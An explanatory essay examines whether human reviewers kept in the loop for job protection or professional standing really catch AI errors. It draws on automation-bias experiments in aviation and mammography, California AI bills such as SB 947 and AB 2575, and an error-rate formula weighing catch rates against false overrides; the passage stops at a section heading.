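# Whether people kept in the loop for their jobs or standing really oversee AI systems

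## What does it mean to be kept in the loop for status, and what would count as real oversight?

A human in the loop is a person who must review or approve an automated system's output before it takes effect. Examples include a doctor who signs off a computer's reading of a scan and a clerk who confirms a benefit decision that software has drafted. Organisations usually keep a human in the loop to catch the system's mistakes. But they also do so to protect people's jobs, to uphold a profession's standing, or because they see themselves as places where humans decide. A status-retained reviewer is one kept at least partly for such reasons. Employers and the public may still count on that reviewer to catch errors, though it is far from obvious that they should.

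A radiologist in New York might look at a screening mammogram after software has found nothing suspicious in it, agree and sign the report. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, the *Quality standards* for mammography require each report to name the physician who interpreted the image, and a hospital rule, *42 CFR 482.26*, requires the practitioner to sign. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs the city's public hospital system, told a panel that he could replace many radiologists with AI immediately if regulation allowed it, as the trade outlet Radiology Business reported in *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace radiologists with AI*. He would have the software read first and send radiologists only the images it marked as abnormal, so no radiologist would sign the negative scans. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only reading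 would immediately harm and kill patients.

Katz has a budget to balance, and Suhail belongs to the profession that would shrink. Which of them is right depends instead on how many cancers the radiologist finds among the scans the software passed, and on how many healthy women the radiologist calls back.

### Nine roles for a human in the loop

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price observe that policymakers who put a person into an automated process rarely say what the person is for. The paper offers nine possible purposes as examples, not as a complete list.

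| Role | What the person is there for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix factual errors, fit the output to the case, or counter bias | A physician adjusts a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, because the patient refuses them |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory | To give reasons that make the decision legitimate | An official explains a refusal of parole |
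| Dignitary | To spare people from being objects of a machine's decision | A judge passes sentence in person |
| Accountability | To bear liability or blame | A physician keeps the final say over decision-support software |
| Stand-in | To prove that someone has done something about a risk | A reviewer whose presence ticks a box |
| Friction | To slow the system down | A trader must approve each high-speed trade |
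| Warm body | To preserve a human job | A driver stays at the wheel of an automated truck |
| Interface | To connect the system with its users | A tax adviser enters a client's details into a specialised program |

What a person in the loop needs in order to succeed depends largely on their role. Someone who is there to correct errors must have the power to change the result. Someone who is there to explain a decision needs to understand how the machine reached it, but doesn't need power over it. Crootof and colleagues remark that someone who is there to take the blame may only need to be present, even without any power.

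The clearest case of keeping a reviewer for status is the warm body role, which a human can fill "merely by being present", almost regardless of how well they contribute to the decision. Keeping someone in this role puts their worth above the interests of the people whom the system's decisions affect. This can be defensible. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, whose work the article discusses, argues that society should deliberately retain meaningful work because self-worth and community governance depend on it. But other people may be harmed as a result. Saving doctors' jobs looks less attractive if having them in the loop leads to more patient injuries, and keeping truckers at the wheel could mean more accidents.

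People who want to save a job also seldom say so. Crootof and colleagues find that people often present warm body aims as error correction, since any professional can claim to be needed to catch the machine's mistakes. Sometimes the claim is true and the two aims support each other. Even then, this framing hides other remedies. A regulator worried mainly about error could demand a more accurate algorithm, which might eliminate jobs, but that option is overlooked once everyone has agreed that the reviewer is the safeguard.

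A human in the stand-in role serves as proof that somebody has acted in case something is wrong with the automation, whether or not that person checked anything. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently play this role, though they offer no count. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) describe the same danger in organisations in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is formally present but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to judge independently. A record of human review is then weak evidence that the organisation could have stopped a harmful decision. Their paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common such arrangements are.

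A warm body or a stand-in can still catch errors, according to Crootof and colleagues, because one person can fill several of the nine roles at once and a stand-in may turn out to be effective at one of the others. The New York radiologist could have the job because of a rule about quality, the profession's influence and a hospital's wish to have a name on the report, and could still find the cancer that the software missed. Conversely, a person whom a regulator installs purely to correct mistakes may correct none, so the motive for keeping a reviewer does not settle whether the reviewer catches errors.

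Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if they have four things: causal power, meaning some action that changes the outcome; epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to tell when to act; self-control, which includes the ability to keep paying attention; and fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk. Motive matters in the fourth condition, but the motive is the reviewer's, not that of the employer, union or legislature that created or defended the post. A radiologist whose job exists because of lobbying can still meet this condition if they care about finding tumours.

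Causal power, by contrast, depends largely on the system's design. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use ideas from computability theory to sort arrangements by how much the human's answer can change. Under "trivial monitoring", the human can stop the process but not otherwise change its output, like a driver who can only take or ignore the suggested route. Under "endpoint action", the human supplies the last step, like a driver who picks one of several routes. Under "involved interaction", the human and the machine can pass the problem back and forth with no fixed limit. The radiologist, who can write a different report, has more power than a clerk who can only release or withhold a letter. The clerk may still prevent harm by withholding the letter, but even a diligent reviewer cannot correct an output if the design only lets them block it.

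### Real oversight and the error rate after review

The natural test of real oversight is whether review makes outcomes better than they would be without the reviewer, whatever the reason for the reviewer's post. Several recent definitions are similar. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), counts human involvement as effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, rather than being a symbolic gesture. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, say that effective oversight reliably reduces the risks of using the system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe.

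Gaube and colleagues also describe a more demanding goal, synergy, where the human and the AI together outperform either one alone. Real oversight requires less, since a reviewer is worth keeping if the results with them are better than the AI's alone.

Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues cite a later audit, which found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. The difference suggests that reviewers helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. But almost half of the accusations were still false with a reviewer involved, so improving on a bad system is a low standard for oversight.

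For errors, a short formula makes the comparison exact. Let *p* be the AI error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong before review. Let *q* be the catch rate, the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects. Let *f* be the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. A final decision can be wrong because the machine erred and the reviewer missed it, which happens in a share *p*(1 − *q*) of all cases, or because the machine was right and the reviewer spoiled the result, which happens in a share (1 − *p*)*f*. Together:

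error rate after review = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Without the reviewer the error rate is simply *p*. Review therefore reduces errors only if

*pq* > (1 − *p*)*f*

or in words, if the reviewer repairs more outputs than they spoil.

Suppose the machine is wrong in 2% of cases and the reviewer catches 30% of its errors. Out of 10,000 outputs, 200 are wrong; the reviewer fixes 60 and misses 140. If the reviewer also wrongly overrides 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs, that adds 98 new errors, for a total of 238. The error rate rises from 2% to about 2.4%. With a false override rate of 0.2%, the reviewer adds only about 20 errors, and the error rate falls to about 1.6%. The reviewer breaks even at a false override rate near 0.6%. Whether a reviewer with this catch rate helps or harms therefore depends on the false override rate, which discussions of oversight often leave out. Gaube and colleagues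 do mention it, warning that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases.

As an AI system improves, a reviewer can wrongly override it fewer times before adding more errors than they remove. At the panel where Katz spoke, another hospital chief, David Lubarsky, said that when his system's AI gives a negative result for a woman who is not at high risk, it is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. (The figure is low partly because few such women have cancer, and it does not measure the share of cancers the software misses.) A radiologist who rechecked 10,000 of those negative scans and caught 30% of the errors would find about one cancer. If the radiologist also needlessly recalled two of the other 9,997 women, there would be four errors instead of three.

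Few people would call that a failure, because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second appointment. The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which can be corrected by multiplying each side of the condition by a weight for how bad that side's error is. If a missed cancer counted as much as 100 needless recalls, the same radiologist could recall about 90 healthy women per 10,000 before doing more harm than good. The weight of 100 is only an illustration, and people who agree on every measurement may still disagree about what the weight should be.

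The formula also assumes that a caught error gets corrected. This is false for Chiodo and colleagues' trivial monitor, who can halt a wrong output but cannot replace it with the right one. The formula further assumes that everyone can tell which outputs are wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives a hiring example where they cannot. A provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. The system then picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. That signals unfairness by the provider's own measure, but whether the output is unfair is still left to the discretion of the overseer or a supervisor. When the standard is open to judgment like this, *q* and *f* have no settled values.

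*p* may also change when the reviewer leaves. Ben Green, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, argues that requirements for human oversight lend legitimacy to faulty government algorithms. If an agency would not have run a bad system without a human signature, we should compare the reviewed system with a better system or none. A reviewer who seems useful compared with the bad system alone may have helped bring that system into use.

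Rubber-stamping, or approving outputs without examining them enough to notice an error, is one extreme of the formula. Someone who approves everything has a *q* and an *f* of zero, so the final error rate is the same as the machine's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) infers that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. But overriding more often is not enough by itself. Crootof and colleagues point out that people who try to flag more true cases will typically flag more false ones too, so a reviewer who merely becomes more suspicious will tend to raise *q* and *f* together. Only better discernment, from more time, better evidence or greater skill, can be expected to raise *q* without raising *f*.

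Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed oversight jobs may override outputs on purpose to feel "needed". A reviewer kept in the loop for status who worries about looking superfluous has a reason to do so, and by this measure would do more harm than a colleague who signs everything unread.

### Three human weaknesses, and why the evidence is indirect

Most of what researchers know about reviewers' catch rates comes from work on three weaknesses.

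Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's recommendation, or the absence of one, over contrary evidence. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational for people to attend to something else. They add that a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness.

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles on an uneventful day may be unable to keep their mind from wandering, even if they intend to pay attention.

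Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice once a machine does the task. The Code of Federal Regulations requires physicians who read mammograms to interpret at least 960 examinations in 24 months to keep them in practice, but that clause does not distinguish scans they read unaided from scans that software read first.

Automation bias, vigilance decrement and deskilling all lower the catch rate, and deskilling may raise the false override rate too. None of these effects depends on why the reviewer has the post, so findings about pilots, clinicians and office staff bear on status-retained reviewers, but only indirectly. Studies of human review typically record what the machine recommended and what the person did. Few if any record whether the post would exist without a union, a licensing rule or a hospital's self-image. Researchers would find this hard to record, because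 motives are mixed and because, as Crootof and colleagues observe, people who want to save jobs tend to argue in terms of correcting errors.

A direct test would compare reviewers who have the same task, machine, training and time per case, and who differ only in why they were kept in the loop. Without such a test, the general findings show how reviewers are likely to behave. Applying them to reviewers kept for their status assumes that the reason for keeping them has not also changed their workload, their authority or their willingness to check the machine's work.

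## Who wants human reviewers kept, and how do they defend it?

Unions and professional associations are among the main supporters of human review in the United States, and some say they want to protect jobs as well as the public. In 2026 the California Nurses Association and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored AB 2575, a state bill on AI in health care. The federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, said in a National Nurses United press release (2026) that the bill would ensure AI tools "are controlled by humans and do not replace our jobs".

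The American Medical Association, the largest association of US physicians, prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", to stress that software should assist human intelligence and not replace it. Crootof and colleagues find this entirely predictable, given the debate over whether AI will replace some kinds of physician. They add that lawyers likewise stress the need for human lawyers, and that fighter pilots resist the idea that drones could replace them. The wording alone is weak evidence of motive, because a doctor who distrusted the software and thought only of patients could choose the same term. Some doctors also hope AI will leave them more time for human contact.

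The opponents have interests too, since employers would have to pay for the reviewers. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026) shows that it opposed SB 947, a California bill on automated firing, through a coalition. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed a nurses' union bill to give a doctor or nurse the final say in a patient's care. These groups said the bill's definition of AI could cover tools that are already regulated and widely used.

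Unions also had political leverage. As Johnson reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026), labour leaders told Governor Gavin Newsom that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. When such bargaining creates a reviewer's post, the final text sets the reviewer's powers, which vary widely.

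### What the bills give the reviewer

*Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) sorts US bills that require a human in the loop into four classes.

| Class of bill | What the person must or may do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | Take some part in the decision | A 2025 Virginia law requires human involvement in critical criminal justice decisions |
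| Worker-in-command | Reject, change or override the output | A 2025 federal bill would let health workers override decision software when they judge this best for the patient |
| Independent evaluation | Look at evidence beyond the output | A 2026 Washington bill would stop schools from disciplining students on an algorithm's prediction without an independent human investigation |
| Protected tasks | Do the task themselves | A 2026 Illinois bill would reserve nursing assessments, care plans and triage for people |

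Simple human review is the least demanding requirement, since an official who glances at a risk score and agrees with it has arguably taken part in the decision. Khan notes that some of these bills only make companies report whether a person took part, and that others drop the duty to disclose the use of AI once a person has reviewed the document. Under such a rule, a company benefits from having a reviewer, however little the reviewer reads.

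Bills that reserve tasks for people defend jobs most directly. But if a nurse must carry out the assessment, the nurse has no machine output to approve, so the question of how often reviewers catch errors hardly arises.

The other two classes of bill try to equip a reviewer to catch errors, worker-in-command bills by giving the reviewer power and independent-evaluation bills by providing evidence. Several of these bills lost those provisions as they moved through the legislature.

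SB 947 is the clearest case. Under an earlier version, described in a California Legislature analysis, an employer that relied mainly on an automated system to discipline or fire someone had to have a human reviewer "conduct an independent investigation". So Khan, writing in August 2026, counted the bill among those that give more weight to human evaluation. Newsom signed a different text in September. The version in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), a bill-tracking page, requires a human to "corroborate" the decision and lets that person use the data that went into the system's output. The reviewer may also use personnel files, witness interviews and other outside evidence, but doesn't have to.

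Suppose the software marks a warehouse worker as idle because a scanner was broken. A reviewer who rechecks the scanner data will see the same idle hours and confirm the mistake. One who talks to the supervisor may discover the fault, but the law accepts either kind of review.

The law does give the reviewer some real power. If the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or fire the worker. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. Each violation carries a $500 civil penalty. The law takes effect in July 2027, so nobody knows yet what these reviewers will catch.

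Khan gives two more examples. SB 1011, a California bill on critical infrastructure, would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version also barred companies from using designs or performance targets that might push workers into accepting the model's recommendations. A right to override helps workers less if their managers count overrides against them, so the dropped clause on performance targets may have mattered as much as the "unimpeded authority" that stayed in the bill. A 2025 New York bill originally let journalists and other media staff accept, reject or edit AI output for their newsroom.

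Unions also pursue human review through contracts. Khan says they are negotiating strong provisions that account for how people and machines interact in particular workplaces, and sees these as templates for legislators. SB 947 exempts workers whose union contract explicitly waives the law, sets out their pay and conditions, and protects them from algorithmic management. The law does not require this protection to include a human reviewer, so a union could give up the reviewer in exchange for something its members value more, such as limits on surveillance.

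### Sign-off as ceremony

An organisation may also keep a reviewer because of how it sees itself or wants others to see it. In their classic paper *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures, such as departments, job titles and procedures, because society expects a proper organisation to have them. An organisation that conforms looks legitimate and attracts support more easily, whether or not the structures help with the work.

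Sometimes the official structure gets in the way of the work. Organisations then separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They keep the written procedure, but staff do what the work requires, and managers avoid inspecting closely, assuming that everyone is acting in good faith.

Human sign-off could easily decouple from actual review in this way. A bank whose staff believe that people make its lending decisions might keep a signature line on every loan file while the time spent on each file falls from twenty minutes to one. This could happen without anyone intending to deceive. If the theory fits, we should expect such organisations to record carefully who signed but keep little record of what the signers caught.

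The theory long predates current AI, and evidence that firms keep reviewers for this reason is thin. A company rarely has to explain its self-image, whereas a union has to state its position in public when it backs a bill. The nearest documented case is a public agency, the Austrian Public Employment Service. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes how the agency uses an algorithm to help decide what assistance job seekers get. The agency praises the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but calls it a mere "second opinion" that requires human review when responding to public worries. This shows an organisation using its reviewers to reassure people, but gives little evidence of how carefully those reviewers work.

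*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) cites Meyer and Rowan's point that people often accept a decision because they can see signs of a regular procedure. The paper itself is about the human who only appears to be in the loop, which it calls "skeuomorphic humanity". In design, a skeuomorph is a feature that imitates a part that once had a function, like the shutter click on a phone camera. In the paper's example, a clerk at a motor vehicle office rejects a digital insurance card because the rules require paper. The applicant sees a person and thinks a good argument might help, but the clerk has no authority to make an exception.

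Defenders of human reviewers see some value in the appearance of human oversight. A familiar human face can ease people into using a new system. Many people think a human should deliver a grave diagnosis even if software made it. The law also sometimes protects appearances, for example by requiring judges to step aside from a case merely because they might seem biased.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues set two harms against this. The person affected wastes effort appealing to someone who cannot help, and loses a real chance to contest the decision. The public also cannot properly debate whether to automate a kind of decision if it believes people are still making it.

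To the person affected by a decision, a reviewer who rubber-stamps looks much like a clerk without authority, but the remedies differ. The clerk needs permission to depart from the rules. The reviewer already has that permission but never uses it, and may need more time, better evidence or a reason to care.

### What a person may know that the data leave out

The defenders' best argument is that people close to the case have knowledge the system lacks. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention a machine-learning system that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. Such patients had done well in the historical data only because doctors had given them much better care. A hospital that relied on the system alone might have withheld the care that kept them alive. A doctor who knows why asthmatic patients did well can catch this mistake.

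Workers report smaller cases of the same kind. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health care company Kaiser, told Johnson that her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. A person listening to her calls could allow for the hoarseness.

Green doubts that people use such knowledge reliably. He collected 41 policy documents that require or advise human oversight of government algorithms, and compared their assumptions with research on how people behave. He finds that most of this research suggests people cannot do what the policies expect. Some people follow the algorithm too readily. London police officers, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Others depart from the algorithm's advice badly. Judges in several US jurisdictions have often overridden recommendations to release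 defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In the error formula's terms, the police show a low catch rate, and the judges may show a high false override rate, though that depends on which releases one thinks were right.

Green also reports a counterexample, in which staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. They may have done better than the police because they had their own information about the family, while an officer comparing two faces has little beyond what the machine supplied. If so, the right to consult independent evidence deserves more attention than the right to override, and California's decision to make such evidence optional was a real loss.

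Green's second objection is that policymakers may approve a tool they would otherwise have rejected because they believe a human will catch its mistakes. This objection would hold even if reviewers caught a fair number of errors. He illustrates it with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, as long as they kept their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

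Green thinks this reasoning is self-defeating. Using the score is pointless if it may only support sentences that judges would have reached anyway. To improve sentences, it has to change some of them, and then a judge's discretion gives little protection against a bad score. He concludes that a court unwilling to permit the tool without human oversight had little evidence for permitting it with oversight.

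The argument is weaker at a hospital that would buy the software anyway, because the choice there is whether to use it with or without a reviewer.

Defenders can reply that Green's evidence describes reviewers who weren't equipped to do the job. AB 2575 would have changed some of the conditions reviewers work under. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), health workers whose employer gave them decision-support software would have received a written notice explaining it. An analysis by the California State Assembly adds that the bill would have barred employers from retaliating against workers for overriding the technology or for complying with it. Protecting both choices is sensible, because a rule that protected only overrides might have encouraged needless ones.

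Green would accept some of this. He does not want governments to abandon human oversight, and he says that how much better design could improve it is an open empirical question. But he notes that judges have long had the authority to override and have often used it badly, and that explanations sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more.

His alternative is to hold the institution responsible for the choice. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the tool improves human decisions. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. A status-retained reviewer could pass this test by catching enough errors. Khan's account of the four classes mentions no bill requiring anyone to measure what reviewers catch, and SB 947 does not require it either.

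### Reasons that do not depend on catching errors

Some defenders would keep human reviewers even if those reviewers turned out to catch few errors. Frank Pasquale wants society to retain meaningful work, and he also gives an economic reason. As Crootof and colleagues summarise it, human decision-makers are expensive, but their wages pay for the consumption on which the economy depends.

The economic reason supports paying people, but it gives little reason to pay them for checking a machine. Crootof and colleagues add that protecting existing jobs tends to favour people who are already established, at the expense of newcomers and others with a stake in the system. A job approving outputs all day, with no time to examine them, also provides a wage but may not provide much meaning, which is a problem on Pasquale's own terms. Khan quotes the researchers Sarah Fox and Samantha Shorey, who use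 the term "augmentation-washing" for talk of enhancing workers that hides technology that makes their jobs worse. Employers who want to strip a job of its substance can therefore use the medical association's favourite word, just as a profession can use it to protect jobs.

The argument from dignity has two versions. In the strong version, a decision by a machine treats a person as an object, and merely involving a human prevents this. In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the human protects dignity by, for example, considering the person's circumstances or giving them a way to contest the result. A reviewer who approves decisions without looking at the case might satisfy the strong version but not the weaker one, because they cannot take the person's circumstances into account.

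A human can also make a decision more acceptable by giving reasons. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. They warn that a person in the loop could make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the reasons given are accurate. Public trust would then rise without any change in the decisions.

Delay is different because a slow reviewer can be useful without noticing any errors, like the trader who must approve each high-speed trade. Legislators can also choose which decisions are delayed. Khan describes a 2026 Washington law that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a health care benefit, so approvals need not wait. The rule also limits the damage a careless reviewer can do, since a wrong override gives a patient a benefit rather than removing one. But reviewers who approve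 in seconds cause little delay, and a busy employer has good reason to want them to be quick.

Another reason to keep a reviewer is as a fallback who can take over when the system breaks down. This may be the best reason for keeping a person who catches almost nothing in ordinary cases, since a rare failure may not occur while anyone is measuring the catch rate. It works only if the person can still do the job unaided. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, and some analysts blame lost skill for the crew's failure to recover from the stall that followed.

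### Blame without control

Finally, defenders argue that if a human makes the final decision, somebody is accountable for it. The best-known objection is Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

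Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators inferred the level from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they believed there was too much water and shut off pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and the designers had given the operators misleading instruments.

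The case is also evidence against simply trusting humans as a fallback. The operators overrode an automatic system that was working correctly, a false override with very high stakes. Elish argues that they acted on wrong information, and that people who were not in the room had determined what they could see.

People can assign blame quickly after an accident. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time, was off while that software was driving. Days later the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Video showed her looking down before the impact, so she played a part in the crash. But Uber had given her a task that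 people do badly, sitting idle for long periods and then reacting at once.

Elish does not think this always happens. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, lawsuits and press reports blamed the manufacturer and its software. Elish studies a few famous accidents and how the public understood them, so her work shows how blame can shift but not how often it does.

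This shift of blame matters for oversight as well as for fairness. Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the people who had used the match, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", even though he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. If leaders and vendors can blame a detective, they have less reason to replace the tool. Its error rate then stays high, and a better reviewer can correct only some of the errors.

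Labour wants to limit who can use the reviewer as a defence. In its fact sheet on AB 2575, the California Nurses Association (2026) said that companies should not escape liability merely by pointing to a health worker in the loop. According to the summary in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the bill would have barred any company that developed, modified, selected or deployed the software from arguing that a worker's failure to override it was a superseding cause. A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the legal link between the company's conduct and the harm.

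Khan describes the bill as protecting health workers from liability, but this clause is narrower. It would have kept the company in the case without excusing the nurse, who might still have been partly at fault. That is probably the better design for accountability. A human decision-maker is worth having partly because they can be held liable, and full protection would remove that benefit. But a reviewer who carries all the liability becomes Elish's crumple zone. If liability is shared, a court can consider how much control each party had.

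Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, as GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) records. According to LegiScan, California already bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A hospital sued by a patient there cannot use that defence, but it may still try to blame the nurse who did not override the software.

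## How often do clinicians catch a wrong AI recommendation?

A hospital that blames a nurse for not overriding its software assumes a careful person would have noticed the error. Experiments on automation bias test that assumption. Much of this research builds on a simulated flight task from *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999).

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the computer could be wrong, but said that the gauges and map never were. Out of 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave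 a wrong instruction on six others.

The students followed about 65% of the wrong instructions, although their instruments showed something else. Psychologists call this an error of commission. The students also made errors of omission, missing 41% of the events that the computer failed to announce. Students without the computer missed only 3% of the same events, so the events were easy to see, and the other students missed them because they relied on the computer to announce them.

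The computer still helped on balance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to about 84. But oversight should be judged against the computer alone, which was right on 88. The students corrected between five and six of its 12 errors, nearly half, but made mistakes on about five of the 88 events it had handled correctly, so they improved the result by less than one event.

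Skitka then tested several remedies on another 144 students. Some worked with a co-pilot, who shared the job of watching the instruments while also doing arithmetic problems. Adding the co-pilot made no difference to either kind of error. Neither did training that told students they must verify every instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance helped a little. Students who heard the explanation followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing what the computer left out. Requiring a second signature after a failure may therefore help less than an organisation expects.

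Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Reviewers' descriptions of how they check a system are therefore weak evidence of what they do.

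### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion on the screen

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known clinical experiment. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. For each mammogram, they saw a category suggested by what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

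| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Even they missed more than half of the AI's errors.

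The last column gives the catch rate. The middle column implies that radiologists in all three groups also changed nearly one in five correct suggestions to a wrong category. With 30% of the test suggestions wrong, the error formula gives an error rate after review of about 38% for the inexperienced group, 36% for the moderately experienced and 29% for the very experienced. Only the very experienced group improved on the supposed AI's 30%, and only slightly. Some of the changes may have been between neighbouring categories, which would matter much less than a missed cancer.

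The researchers made up the suggestions without using an AI, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to bad advice that they believe comes from software. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) accepts the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to such advice, but not as an estimate of how often they would follow it in a clinic. A real product's mistakes might be easier or harder to spot than invented ones. The label "AI" may matter less than expected, since Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to a machine or a human expert.

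The high error rate is harder to interpret. Screening software is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. Radiologists who keep running into errors may become suspicious, in which case the experiment overstates how many they would catch at work. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* provides some support for this. It surveyed health workers who use generative AI to write clinical documents, and those who had seen the tools make errors reported checking more of the text. On the other hand, no patient's health depended on the experiment, so the radiologists may have tried less hard than usual. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

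Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so their study does not show how well the radiologists would have done without any. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British breast screening programme read 60 cases unaided and then again six weeks later with commercial software. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 cases in which it had marked something harmless.

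Without the software, the median reader found 71% of the 14 cancers that the software missed, or 10 of them. With it, the median reader found 39%, or between five and six. The readers evidently could find several cancers that they overlooked when the software failed to mark them. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points on these images when using the software, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' explanation that people searched less when the software had not highlighted the right area. The change in eye movements seems small for such a large drop in detection, so it may be only part of the reason.

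False alarms did not make readers' judgement worse. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases that the software had wrongly marked, up from 21% when they worked alone. The images were difficult, and most readers would still have recalled most of the women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers suggest software makers concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because people may dismiss false alarms for themselves. A mark gives a radiologist a particular spot to check, but to find a cancer the software missed, the radiologist has to search the whole image, which the lack of a mark discourages.

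The study is small, and every reader did the unaided round first. The order probably does not explain the fall, though, because practice would normally make people better the second time. If the result holds, it matters for the New York dispute, where Katz wants to remove radiologists from the scans that the software has passed. A radiologist who sees the software's output before reading the image may catch far fewer of its misses than one who reads the image first.

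### Physicians with wrong advice in writing

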